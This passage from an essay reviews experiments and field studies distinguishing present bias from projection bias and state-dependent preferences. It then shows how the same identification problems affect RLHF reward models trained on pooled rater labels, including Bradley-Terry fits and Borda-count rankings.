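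In the first and last rows of the table, time passes but hunger stays the same. People who were hungry both times could judge what they would want from their current appetite, yet nine of the 11 who chose fruit gave it up a week later. Among people who were full both times, 62 percent of those who had chosen fruit gave it up. Misjudged hunger explains these reversals poorly, and Read and van Leeuwen prefer present bias as the explanation. They compare these participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette and know exactly how much they want that cigarette.

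A difference between women and men also supports the present-bias explanation. Both made similar choices in advance, but women took more junk food than men on the day. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this from a survey in which more women than men regarded sweet food as pleasant but unhealthy, since present bias should matter most for such food. But the experiment holds only hunger constant, using the time of day as a stand-in. Appetites can vary for other reasons, so Strack and Taubinsky's time-consistent account of the snack data remains possible.

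### Craving

Michael Sayette, George Loewenstein and colleagues reported a similar experiment with 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). Psychologists call a state "hot" when a person feels a strong drive such as hunger, craving or fatigue, and "cold" otherwise. In a cold-to-hot empathy gap, a person in a cold state fails to foresee how they will feel or act when the drive returns, and in a hot-to-cold gap, a person in a hot state fails to foresee how they will feel once the drive has passed.

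In the first session, smokers named the smallest payment they would accept to delay a cigarette by five minutes in a second session several days later. They knew that they would have gone without nicotine for at least 12 hours before the second session, and that the researchers would check this with a breath test. One group had also gone without nicotine for 12 hours before the first session, while another had smoked as usual. (A third group came only once, while craving.) In the second session, with a lit cigarette in front of them, the smokers unexpectedly got the chance to name a new price.

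Smokers who had smoked before the first session asked for less than those who were craving, and they raised their price by more in the second session. Again, present bias cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both were pricing the same five minutes on the same future day. Sayette concluded in *Trouble Quitting?*, a University of Pittsburgh press release about the study, that smokers who are not craving fail to appreciate how powerful their cravings will be.

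Another result from the same experiment makes this less certain. The smokers also predicted how strong their urge to smoke would be in the second session, and according to Krügel and Uhl, those who had just smoked did not predict it significantly worse than those who were craving. If those who had just smoked knew how strong the urge would be, they may have named a low price because they disapproved of it. A smoker who dislikes his addiction might want to hold his later self to a low price.

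This evidence is limited. With fewer than 98 people in the two groups, a real difference in accuracy could easily have failed to reach significance. A smoker may also know that his urge will be nine out of ten without realizing how much he would pay to relieve it.

Read and van Leeuwen had raised the same doubt about their snack experiment, asking how much of the change between the two choices came from an inability to predict and how much from trying to impose a better judgment on a future self. A surprise revision cannot separate these explanations. Participants believe their first choice is final, so choosing fruit is both a forecast and a commitment. The researchers then let them change that choice without having asked whether they wanted to be bound by it.

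### Offering people a commitment

Uhl (2011), in *Challenging the Intrapersonal Empathy Gap*, therefore told participants about the second choice in advance and let them decide how much it should count. He invited 170 students in Jena, Germany, to two short online sessions and a visit to the laboratory, each a week apart. The visit was only to collect their pay, which depended on when they arrived. Arriving between 6.00 and 6.15 in the morning paid €16.90, and each later quarter-hour slot paid 80 cents less, down to €8.10 for arriving between 8.45 and 9.00. Students chose one of these 12 slots in each online session, and they got nothing if they then arrived late.

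Half of the students had their first online session between 10.30 and 11.00 in the morning, when they were presumably rested, and their second between 5.30 and 6.00, when they were presumably sleepy. The other half had the sessions in the opposite order. Before first choosing a slot, each student learned when the second session would be and that a random draw would decide which choice counted. The student then filled a virtual urn with ten balls, either eight for today's choice and two for next week's, which amounts to a commitment, or two for today's and eight for next week's.

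This design controls well for the passage of time. Both choices concerned a morning at least a week away, when the student would get up and receive the money within hours of each other, so β should cancel out of both choices. If the approaching date changed people's minds in some other way, it should have moved both groups in the same direction, whereas sleepiness should move them in opposite directions.

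A student who gives his later choice most of the weight presumably does not expect to disagree with it. If he then changes his mind in a predictable direction, it looks as though he failed to foresee the change. Uhl therefore concentrated on the students who had declined the commitment. The table gives the average slot, where 1 is the earliest and 12 the latest:

| Order of sessions | Commitment | Students | First choice | Second choice |
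|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, then sleepy | Declined | 31 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| Rested, then sleepy | Chosen | 34 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Sleepy, then rested | Declined | 19 | 2.37 | 1.84 |

Students who were rested when they declined the commitment chose almost the same slots a week later when they were sleepy, so Uhl found no cold-to-hot gap. There was a hot-to-cold gap, because students who were sleepy when they declined it chose slots about eight minutes earlier, on average, once they were rested. Present bias could not have caused this change, since it would make people less willing to get up as the day approached.

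Uhl concludes that calm people who plan against their later desires may foresee those desires and disagree with them, rather than mispredict them. But the evidence for this is thin. The hot-to-cold result depends on 19 people and has a p-value of 0.045 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.09 in the more usual two-sided test. The rested students who chose the commitment also did not measurably change their minds when sleepy, which makes it hard to tell from this experiment whether people foresee a change of preference. Uhl suggests that these students may have kept to their plan because they had resolved to, and that choosing the commitment was enough to help them.

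There was also little room for students to plan to get up earlier, because in every group in the table, at least half chose the earliest slot in each session.

Dropout is another problem. Of the 85 students who were to start with the sleepy session, 26 withdrew before it and 35 had left by the end. In the other order, where students learned of the early session only after they had begun, the numbers were 7 and 20. Uhl expected this and warns that it makes the slots chosen in the two orders hard to compare, because students who hate early rising were the most likely to leave. Comparing each student's first and second choices avoids that difficulty, but it covers only the students who were willing to log in before 6 a.m.

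Krügel and Uhl studied early rising again in *Is Only One of My Selves Authentic?* (2023). They found that people value early-morning sleep differently when they are rested and when they are not, and that the passage of time could not explain the difference. They take this as evidence of a conflict between states that people are aware of. They say theirs was the only study that had tried to separate the effects of time and state in this way, and they call for similar studies of other decisions.

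### Whether people mean their commitments

Uhl's method assumes that students thought about their choice of balls. But people may accept a commitment by mistake, because they do not care, or because they guess that the experimenter wants them to. His students had several reasons to choose carelessly. Commitment cost them nothing, and they could not split the balls evenly, so even those with no preference had to pick an option. Students who intended to take the earliest slot in both sessions would have got the same result whichever balls they put in the urn.

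The overall rates would be consistent with many students being indifferent about whether to commit. Of the students who completed both online sessions, 52 percent of those who started rested and 62 percent of those who started sleepy chose the commitment. Uhl notes that about a third of people do so in other experiments. The higher rate among sleepy students is also odd given his conclusion that people plan against their later selves mainly when calm. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that the sober self hides the bottle from the drunken self, but not the other way round.

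However, the students who committed themselves while rested made more ambitious plans. Their average slot was 1.82, compared with 2.77 for those who declined, a difference of about 14 minutes. If everyone had filled the urn at random, there should have been no such difference. Uhl takes this as a sign that students with ambitious plans wanted to protect them from a sleepy self, though here too the p-value is just under 0.05 in a one-sided test. The instructions mentioned only balls and draws, never "commitment", so students who wanted to please the experimenter had less of a hint about what he hoped to find.

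Making people pay would discourage careless choices. In *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) offered to sell participants the right to change their minds, which is the opposite of a commitment. Of the 114 people for whom they have data, 44 wanted to buy it. Someone who feared only giving in to temptation would have no reason to pay for that right, so these people probably expected to learn something worth acting on.

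### Fresh and tired workers

The student with the essay forms his plan when he is rested and abandons it when he is tired. In *Times Are Changing*, Zhang (2021) randomly assigned tiredness to study how it affects such decisions. In each of two online sessions, two days apart, 430 people had to count the zeros in ten large grids of ones and zeros. During the first session they also named the lowest wage, up to £1, at which they would count one more grid, either at the end of that session or at the end of the next. A random half named their wage after one grid, and the other half after nine.

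A two-minute break always came before the extra grid, so everyone would face it after the same amount of work and the same rest. How tired they felt when naming a wage should have made no difference, but it did:

| State when naming the wage | Extra grid later that day | Extra grid in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, after one grid | 34p | 34p |
| Tired, after nine grids | 44p | 38p |

Zhang then considers a researcher who does not know about these states and estimates how much people discount the future over two days. If she compares the 34p that fresh people asked for future work with the 44p that tired people asked for work that day, she gets a discount factor of 0.77, which looks like strong impatience. If she compares tired people's wage for future work with fresh people's wage for work that day, she gets 1.11, which is 44 percent higher and makes it look as though people cared more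 about the future than the present.

Zhang calls the 44 percent an upper bound, since few researchers would mix the groups in this way. But even a researcher who studied only one group would get an estimate that depended on which group it was. The fresh group's wages imply a discount factor close to 1, and the tired group's imply about 0.87. Zhang thinks the more likely explanation is that tired people predict their future tiredness more accurately when the work is further off, though they might instead discount the future more.

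Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, time preferences cannot explain why tired people asked for more. The experiment is a weaker test of present bias, since even the work "later that day" came after a break. If "now" lasts only minutes, as it may for effort, nobody was choosing about immediate work, and the experiment could not have detected the effect of β.

Zhang's participants also predicted how tired the extra grid would leave them, and these predictions were wrong in the same way as the wages. Fresh participants predicted less tiredness than those who had nearly finished did, and neither group's prediction matched what participants reported after the break. This is direct evidence of misprediction, whereas Sayette's smokers asked for too little even though they predicted their urges fairly well.

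In the second session, Zhang again randomly assigned people to name a wage when fresh or when tired. This time the two groups asked for about the same wage, mostly because the tired group asked for less than before. Their predictions of tiredness also converged. Zhang infers that people had mispredicted how they would feel because they had little experience of the task, and that they learned from doing it once. Projection bias in its original form does not depend on inexperience, so it should have persisted.

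This bears on an objection that Krügel and Uhl raise against explaining everyday behaviour by projection bias. They argue that someone who orders a salad for the next day's lunch, finds that he would rather have had meat, and then places the same order again must have forgotten his disappointment. Remembering that he regretted the order would be enough for him to avoid repeating it, even if he did not understand why his tastes change.

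Zhang's participants learned in this way. But Read and van Leeuwen's office workers had been getting hungry in the late afternoon for years, and their appetite when choosing still affected what they ordered for the following week. Either hunger distorts predictions in a way that experience does not correct, or some of the workers made no prediction and, when full, simply thought they should eat fruit.

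### Reversals that present bias cannot produce

Casari and Dragone designed a task in which present bias should never make anyone change their mind. Participants had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise once, on the day of the first session, two weeks later or four weeks later, and received €30 after attending all three sessions. They ranked the three dates in the first session. Those who had not heard the noise by the second session ranked the two remaining dates again.

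Suppose that the noise causes a person the same discomfort, c, whenever he hears it. On the first day, he weighs that discomfort as c if he hears the noise at once, βδc if he hears it in two weeks, and βδ²c if he hears it in four weeks, where δ is now the discount factor for two weeks. If δ is below 1, he prefers the last date. Two weeks later he compares c with βδc and still prefers to wait. So an impatient person should put the noise off for as long as possible and never revise that plan, whatever his β.

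Most people did the opposite. Of the 161 whose rankings Casari and Dragone report, 107 wanted to hear the noise that same day, perhaps because they dreaded having something unpleasant ahead. Changes of plan were also common. Casari and Dragone think uncertainty about future utility most likely plays a substantial role in these changes. They give the example of a farmer who intends to plant a high-yield crop but switches to a hardier one when he learns that the year will be dry.

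Yoram Halevy's 2015 experiment tested more directly whether present bias explains why people change their plans. Researchers often measure present bias in a single sitting by asking people to choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, first when both are far off and then when both are close. A full test requires three choices. In January, a person chooses between $100 in 26 weeks and $110 in 30 weeks, and also between $100 immediately and $110 in four weeks. In July, after the 26 weeks have passed, the same person chooses again between $100 immediately and $110 in four weeks.

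Economists call his preferences stationary if his two January answers agree, meaning he picks the smaller sum both times or the larger sum both times. They call his preferences time-invariant if he answers the question about "at once" the same way in January and July, and time-consistent if his January answer about the distant sums agrees with his July answer. Any two of these properties imply the third, as Halevy proved in general form.

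An experiment run in a single sitting tests only whether preferences are stationary. A researcher who concludes from it that a person will abandon their plans has to assume that the person's preferences are time-invariant. The β formula relies on the same assumption, because it weights rewards by how far off they are, regardless of the date.

Halevy found that this assumption often fails. At least half of his participants were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. The others kept to their choices but would have looked inconsistent in a single sitting. About half of the people who changed their minds had stationary preferences. They showed no present bias on any one date, so their preferences must have changed between dates, which could happen because of a new state or new information.

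These experiments may also separate the two explanations less cleanly than intended, because a person's state might change his β. *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, an article from the Psychonomic Society, describes an experiment in which people came to the laboratory either after a ten-hour fast or within two hours of eating. They then made 35 choices, such as between five chocolate bars now and ten in four hours, with delays of up to a year.

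*Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (2019) reports that hungry people discounted delayed rewards more steeply, even when the rewards could not relieve their hunger. If tiredness has the same effect, the student with the essay may be more present-biased at 11 p.m. than at breakfast, as well as finding the writing harder. An experiment that made him tired would then change both at once.

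### Asking people what they will choose

Commitments show only indirectly whether people foresee a change of mind. In a 2019 experiment by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, participants repeatedly decided over several weeks how much unpleasant work to do for later payments, and also predicted what they would decide on later dates. The work they chose to do for these payments measures how much their preferences changed, and the predictions help show whether they expected the change.

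Suppose again that the student asks for $10 at breakfast and $11 at night for an hour of transcription, and that a researcher also asks him at breakfast what price he will name at night. If he answers $10, he does not foresee the change. If he answers $11, he foresees the change and disagrees with it, so his breakfast price does not come from a mistaken prediction about himself.

But an answer of $10 fits both naive present bias and projection bias, so the prediction does not distinguish them. Augenblick and Rabin consider projection bias separately, but Zhang judges their results on it inconclusive because they did not design the study to test it.

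To separate the two biases, the researcher could also ask the student for his price at breakfast after a sleepless night. If he has projection bias, he asks for $11 both times, because he is already as tired at breakfast as he will be at night. If he is present-biased, and tiredness changes neither his effort nor his β, he still asks for $10 at breakfast and $11 when he is about to do the work.

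## What purchases, payments and usage records show

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot control how much a student sleeps, but they can use the weather and paydays, which change people's circumstances on dates they did not choose. Purchase records are usually dated, so a researcher can work out what state a buyer was probably in. Buyers also spend their own money and live with the result, unlike people paid to compare an assistant's answers.

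### Weather on the day of purchase

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) compared the temperature on the order date with whether customers later returned the item, using about two million catalogue orders of cold-weather clothing. When the order date was 30°F (about 17°C) colder, customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return the item. This is a proportional increase, so a 10 percent return rate would rise to about 10.4 percent.

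Ordering a coat on a cold day can be perfectly sensible. The cold may remind people that their old coat has worn out, and one cold day often means that more will follow. But customers with such reasons should keep the coat at least as often as anyone else. Projection bias explains why they keep it less often. Bushong (2025), in lecture slides for a course titled *Behavioral Economics*, gives a formula for what a person with this bias would pay for something that lasts T days:

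willingness to pay = v(today) + (T − 1)·[(1 − α)·v(average) + α·v(today)]

Here v is what the coat is worth to her on a given day. Suppose it lasts 100 days and is worth $1 on an average day and $3 on a very cold one. With an α of 0.5, roughly what Conlin and colleagues estimated, she would pay up to 3 + 99 × 2 = $201 on a very cold day. The correct figure is 3 + 99 × 1 = $102. If the coat costs $150, she orders it. If it then arrives on an average day, she values it at $100 and sends it back.

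Bushong also shows why the mistake mostly leads people to buy too much. Someone who would be better off without the coat will order it if even one of the days on which she considers it is cold enough, whereas someone who should own one goes without only if all of those days are too warm.

Present bias explains the pattern poorly. The coat arrives days after the order, so its warmth is a future benefit whatever the temperature that day, and there is no obvious reason for β to be lower on colder days. Other explanations are harder to exclude. A customer who wrongly expects a harsh winter would also order too readily on a cold day, but her mistake would be about the weather, not her own tastes. Cold days might also attract more hurried customers, who guess at their size.

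In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) looked for a similar effect in more than 40 million vehicle transactions. The weather on the day of purchase considerably influenced whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel drives. They considered present bias, projection bias and salience as possible causes. Salience here means that sunshine draws a buyer's attention to the folding roof.

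Present bias could play some part in a car purchase, since the buyer can drive the car home at once, but its effect would be small. If β is 0.7, the first day of ownership counts as much as about 1.4 later days, which hardly matters for a car that someone will keep for years. Projection bias would change the value the buyer places on all of those years. However, the purchase alone does not show whether projection bias or salience caused it, and a sunny day may only bring forward a purchase that the buyer had already planned.

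Krügel and Uhl describe two more studies of this kind. Buchheim and Kolaska found that an open-air cinema sold more advance tickets when it was sunny, even though the weather on the day of sale did not predict the weather on the night of the film. Simonsohn found that cloud cover during a visit to an academically demanding university affected whether applicants enrolled there.

Krügel and Uhl object that none of these studies tested whether people mispredicted their later tastes or disagreed with them. Disagreement is an implausible explanation for coat purchases, since few people would want to force a coat on a later self who has no use for it. It is more plausible for choosing a university, because an applicant might sincerely want a life of hard study on a grey day and doubt it on a bright one.

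### Money when credit is limited

Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, argue that choices between earlier and later sums of money may reflect a household's finances rather than its preferences. They gave people in Mali a list of choices between 300 CFA francs (about 60 US cents) in a week and amounts from 50 to 400 francs that day. A second list delayed both payments by a week. Someone who demands more for waiting on the first list than on the second looks present-biased.

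Suppose that a household has 3,000 francs a week for food and can neither save nor borrow. This week it has to spend 1,000 on medicine. If the value of food follows a logarithm, as in one of Dean and Sautmann's examples, an extra franc is worth 1/2,000 this week and 1/3,000 in a normal week. The household is then indifferent between 200 francs today and 300 next week:

200/2,000 = 300/3,000

On the second list, both dates fall in normal weeks, so the household will not accept less than 300 francs on the earlier date. A researcher who ignores the medicine would calculate a β of 200/300, or 0.67, although the household has a β of 1 and no impatience. If the medicine were due next week, the household would turn down anything below 450 francs today and would seem to care more about the future than the present. If a household had planned to wait but took the money when the bill came, it would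 also appear to have reversed its preferences.

With perfect access to credit, the choices would be equally uninformative. Dean and Sautmann consider two people who each have an income of 3 in each of two periods and can borrow or save without interest. The first does not discount the future and consumes 3 in both periods. The second has a δ of one half and consumes 4, then 2. Each has already adjusted spending until one more unit is worth the same now as later, so both take the larger payment, and the experiment measures only the interest rate.

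Most households are somewhere in between and can borrow, but at a cost that rises with the debt. Dean and Sautmann show that measured impatience should then fall after a windfall, rise after an unexpected expense, and be lower for households with more savings. They found all three patterns in three weeks of data from 1,013 households. People were also more impatient in weeks when they spent more. This link came mainly from misfortunes and from spending on food and other necessities.

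Averaging over many weeks does not solve the problem in general. In Dean and Sautmann's model, average choices reveal β only if the household can't borrow or save at all. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Dean and Sautmann count five that found a link between people's finances and their measured time preferences, and three that found none.

In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) used payday to test the same idea in the United States. They recruited 3,821 people with household incomes of $40,000 or less and randomly assigned them to receive an online survey shortly before or after payday. In the first of two studies, participants divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment. The earlier payment would come either that day or four weeks later. Participants also chose between a shorter survey due within five days and a 30-minute survey due within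 35 days, and then between similar surveys about three months later.

People who answered before payday acted as if they were more present-biased about money than those who answered after it, but not about effort. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to limited access to money, since a shortage of cash makes an early payment more valuable but doesn't make half an hour of questions more tiresome. They also found no difference in tests of cognitive function, which counts against the idea that financial strain had impaired people's judgment.

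Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of rich and poor people, who may differ in many ways. But the effort task did not test β precisely, because nobody had to start the shorter survey immediately. About 30 percent of the people who were supposed to answer before payday also started after it, which would have shrunk any difference between the groups. Some economists doubt that people treat payments of this size as part of their wider finances.

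### Variables that change only the future

Another approach is to estimate β from ordinary decisions with the help of an exclusion restriction. This is the assumption that some variable, like the news about the student's exam, changes what a choice will be worth later but not what it is worth today. Suppose the news raises the value of what he learns by writing from 10 to 14. The two accounts of him that both gave 27 percent of evenings now predict different behaviour:

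β = 0.7 and effort 8: 0.7 × 14 − 8 = 1.8, so he writes on 86 percent of evenings

β = 1 and effort 11: 1 × 14 − 11 = 3, so he writes on 95 percent of evenings

Fang and Wang (2010) applied this reasoning to breast cancer screening in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*. In their model, a mammogram imposes immediate burdens, mostly physical and psychological, and may improve a woman's chances of being alive and healthy two years later. One variable was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70. Two women with the same health may face the same discomfort today but have different prospects if one's mother died young. The difference in their screening decisions indicates how much women care about the future.

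Fang and Wang estimated that the women had a β of about 0.72 but expected their future β to be about 0.99, which means they were almost completely naive about their present bias. This might help explain why nearly a quarter of women did not have mammograms as advised.

The result holds only if a mother's medical history doesn't affect how burdensome her daughter finds screening now. A woman who watched her mother die of cancer may dread the examination more than other women. If that dread keeps her away, an analyst who ignores it will conclude that she cares less about her future than she does. The method also requires women to judge the risks correctly, because a woman who underestimates the benefit of screening behaves much like one who knows the benefit but gives it little weight.

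Earlier researchers relied instead on assumptions about the shape of people's preferences or opportunities, and their estimates vary widely. Fang and Wang report that Fang and Silverman estimated β at 0.34 from single mothers' decisions about work and welfare, and that Paserman's estimates from job searches were sensitive to the assumed distribution of wage offers.

Abbring and colleagues examined what exclusion restrictions can establish in theory about the discount factors β and δ. Each restriction gives one equation in β and δ. Two equations usually identify the factors in the sense that they leave a limited number of solutions, possibly more than one.

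In practice, however, Abbring and colleagues find that only the product βδ is easy to estimate precisely. β and δ have nearly the same effect in the equations, differing mainly in that δ applies again with each further period. If the product is 0.72, for example, β could be 0.8 and δ 0.9, or β could be 0.75 and δ 0.96. Both pairs give the same weight to next year. For the year after, the weights are 0.65 and 0.69, so an analyst would have to measure people's response to distant events very accurately to choose between the pairs. Separating β from δ matters because the usual method of judging welfare removes β but keeps δ.

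Abbring and colleagues demonstrate the problem in simulations and say it also arises in data on margarine purchases. The 2025 version of their paper omits the margarine results because they no longer had access to the data, which had not been cleared for release.

Abbring and colleagues also report that the proof in a later version of Fang and Wang's study is incorrect and incomplete. The mammography estimates may still be right, and Abbring and colleagues think the model may well be identified. But their own proof covers only sophisticated people, whereas Fang and Wang's estimates describe women who are almost entirely naive. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking at reversals and commitment instead, but that approach faces the difficulties that Strack and Taubinsky identified.

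### What makes a record informative

The dates in these records let a researcher match a choice with the weather, a payday or another observable state. If she has only the dates, Heidhues and Strack's proof about task completion applies, and she may learn nothing about the present-bias parameter β even from a long record of delays.

Returns and cancellations record a second decision, which the person makes after learning more about the purchase. But they undercount regret, because sending something back takes effort now and brings a refund later. Suppose that a customer paid $150 for a coat that she now values at $125, and that she would pay $20 to avoid the trouble of returning it. With a β of 1, returning it is worth $25 − $20 = $5 to her, so she sends it back. With a β of 0.7, it is worth 0.7 × $25 − $20 = −$2.50, so she keeps it. Present bias can therefore hide some of the mistakes that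 projection bias causes. Conlin and colleagues' comparison still works if returning a coat is equally troublesome whatever the weather was on the order date.

Prices, unlike yes-or-no choices, show how much people care. If a clothing company varied its discounts at random, a researcher could find the discount that raised orders as much as a 30°F drop in temperature, and express the effect of the cold in dollars. Comparing prices at two dates is harder, because the evidence from Mali and from paydays suggests that the value of money, at least money received immediately, often changes for people who are short of cash.

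Comparing one person's choices over time rules out differences between people as an explanation. If the same customer orders coats in both mild and freezing weather but returns mostly the ones she ordered on freezing days, general carelessness or impatience cannot explain the pattern. Records from several winters would also show whether she learns from her disappointments, as Krügel and Uhl would expect.

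## Whether the identification problem carries over to reward models

A developer training a reward model usually knows less about each choice than a researcher with dated purchase records, because she doesn't see the rater's state or a later choice by the same person. A numerical version of the example of the student with the essay shows how much she can't infer from the choices alone.

### Two students, one reward model

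The student compares an answer that contains finished text with one that contains hints. Suppose that finished text is better for him by 2 that night, because it saves effort, and worse by 2.5 later, because he learns less. If his β is 0.6, the difference in value when he labels the answers is

2 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.5

On the Bradley-Terry curve, a lead of 0.5 means he prefers finished text in 62 percent of comparisons.

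Now take a student whose β is 1 but whose tiredness varies. On calm nights finished text saves him effort worth 2, and the difference is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. On tired nights, which are equally common, it saves effort worth 4.38, and the difference is 1.88. He prefers finished text in 38 percent of comparisons on calm nights and 87 percent on tired ones. Over all nights, that comes to

(0.378 + 0.868)/2 = 0.62

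If the developer pools each student's labels, she gets the same reward model from both, with finished text ahead by 0.5.

An assistant that maximizes the learned score writes finished text for both students. This is a mistake every night for the present-biased student, since hints are better by 0.5 once β is set to 1. For the time-consistent student, finished text is a mistake only on calm nights and is better by 0.69 on average.

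In the example, a user labels answers to his own prompt. A paid rater who compares the same two answers has no essay to hand in, so he neither saves the effort nor loses the learning. Present bias could still lead him to favour whichever answer is easier to read and judge, and his state could affect his choice as much as it affects a user's.

### Adding information

If the developer also knows which nights the student was tired, the developer can tell these two accounts apart by sorting the labels by state. The present-biased student picks finished text 62 percent of the time on both kinds of night, while the time-consistent student picks it 38 percent of the time on one kind and 87 percent on the other.

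It does not rule out that fatigue itself lowers β, much as hungry people in one experiment discounted delayed rewards more steeply. If saved effort is always worth 2, and β is 1 on calm nights and about 0.05 on tired ones, the differences are again −0.5 and 1.88, and the labels are identical. A β of 0.05 is hard to believe, but less extreme combinations also fit, such as β falling to 0.6 on tired nights while the value of saved effort rises to 3.38.

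Advance labels help more. Suppose the student sees both answers at breakfast and marks the one he wants to receive at 11 p.m. For the present-biased student, the effort and the learning are now both in the future, so the difference is 0.6 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.3, and he picks finished text 43 percent of the time. The time-consistent student has the same preferences at breakfast as at 11 p.m. If he knows which nights will be tiring, he still picks finished text 62 percent of the time on average. If he doesn't know, he uses the expected difference of 0.69 and picks it 67 percent of the time. A student whose β falls only when he is tired still has a β of 1 at breakfast, so he picks finished text 38 percent of the time.

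| Share of labels that favour finished text | Present bias, β = 0.6 | Effort varies, β = 1 | Fatigue lowers β |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nights pooled | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Calm nights | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| Tired nights | 62% | 87% | 87% |
| In advance, at breakfast | 43% | 62–67% | 38% |

The developer should look mainly at whether the advance figure is above or below 50 percent, because if the student labels more carelessly at breakfast, all his percentages move closer to 50 without crossing it.

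Projection bias complicates this. If the student whose effort varies is rested at breakfast and assumes he always will be (an α of 1), he picks finished text 38 percent of the time, the same rate as if fatigue lowered his β. The developer could distinguish the two explanations by asking for advance labels when the student is tired. He would then pick finished text 87 percent of the time under projection bias, but about 49 percent of the time if fatigue lowers his β, because he would hardly care about either answer.

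New information between the two dates brings the ambiguity back, as one would expect from Strack and Taubinsky's theorem. Suppose a student has a β of 1, and finished text is better for him by 1.25 on four nights in five. On the other nights, hints are better by 6.5 because his teacher will question him about the essay, which he finds out during the day. He picks finished text 43 percent of the time in advance and 62 percent at night, just like the present-biased student, but his changes of mind are not mistakes.

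### Labels averaged over states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general formula for such mixtures. Let r(x, A | s) be the score that a rater in state s would give answer A to prompt x. The share of labels that favour A over B is then

average over s of σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

The developer fits a single difference in scores to this share. Present bias fits into the same formula if each score is the sum of an immediate part and β times a later part:

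r(x, A | s) = now(A, s) + β(s) × later(A, s)

The developer never observes the parts of this sum. She can raise β and lower the immediate benefit, or make one state better and another worse, without changing the data as long as the average stays the same. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the probabilities that people choose one option over another as the fundamental content of comparison data, however those choices came about.

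Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that some effects of state average out over many labels. States that vary independently and push labels in both directions around a stable preference act like noise. But if some states are persistently more common, for instance because raters mostly work at the end of long shifts, their effect remains however many labels the developer collects.

The reward model also understates how much better finished text is for the time-consistent student. The average lead is 0.69, but the model learns only 0.5. The σ curve flattens as leads grow, so his strong preference on tired nights raises the percentage less than it would if the curve were straight. According to *The Sign Estimator*, a study of people who disagree with one another, the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

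### Borda count

With more than two answers, this can change which answer ranks first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model "hidden context". Their examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and kinds of irrationality. They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

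The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores must predict as many wins for each answer as it has in the labels, apart from a small technical correction. A higher score means more predicted wins against every opponent, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score, regardless of how much better it was each time it won.

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which this ranking differs from the one by average utility. Their numbers can stand for three answers to the student, who always picks the one that is worth more to him that night:

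| Answer | 60% of nights | 30% of nights | 10% of nights | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Outline | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Hints | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Finished text is worth more than twice as much as the outline on average, and it wins most comparisons against each of the other answers. But the reward model scores the outline highest, because the outline beats hints by a small margin on nine nights out of ten.

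The two rankings agree if hidden context shifts each answer's value by an amount drawn independently from the same distribution. Fatigue is unlikely to work this way, since it should raise the value of finished text much more than the value of hints.

No algorithm can recover average utility from the labels alone. Suppose there are two equally common states, and finished text is better than hints by 3 in the first and worse by 1 in the second. The average difference is +1. If finished text is instead better by 1 in the first and worse by 3 in the second, the average is −1. The labels split evenly in both cases, so Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that any method must get one of them wrong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to noisy choices, including those that follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Its model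 has several types of rater, each with its own utilities, but the mathematics is the same if the types are states of one person.

Shirali and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking depends on which answers the developer compares. Suppose that half the raters value answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average. If C makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers and A and B are equally common, B also has the highest Borda score. If C makes up 4 percent, A has the highest score instead, even with unlimited labels. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from the answers to 1,519 survey questions and found that changing the comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

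The distortion can also be modest. In another test, they trained reward models on simulated labels from three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations respectively. The standard reward model agreed with the average utility in 89.6 percent of test comparisons. This suggests a developer may often get the ranking right without knowing the raters' types, at least when their disagreement is this simple.

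Average utility is a sensible target for the student whose effort varies, but it does not correct for present bias. If every rater has a β of 0.6 in every state, all the labels give too little weight to later benefits, and averaging does not change that weight.

### Identifying hidden types

Developers could look for hidden types or states directly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly which explanations of disagreement remain possible when raters are anonymous and must pick one of two answers. An even split can mean that every rater decides more or less at random, that half firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forces a choice. If 62 percent of labels favour finished text, up to about 75 percent of them all could come from raters with no preference, assuming they pick at random.

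Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference, and asking a rater to label the same pair twice shows how much of the disagreement is persistent. In Saravanan and colleagues' model the rater's type persists, but the calculation works equally well for a state that lasts all evening. If each student labels the pair twice on one night, the present-biased student's labels agree 53 percent of the time. Those of the student whose effort varies agree 65 percent of the time, because he leans strongly towards finished text on tired nights. The developer could therefore detect a changing state without measuring it, but not from labels given on unrelated nights, when both students' labels would agree 53 percent of the time.

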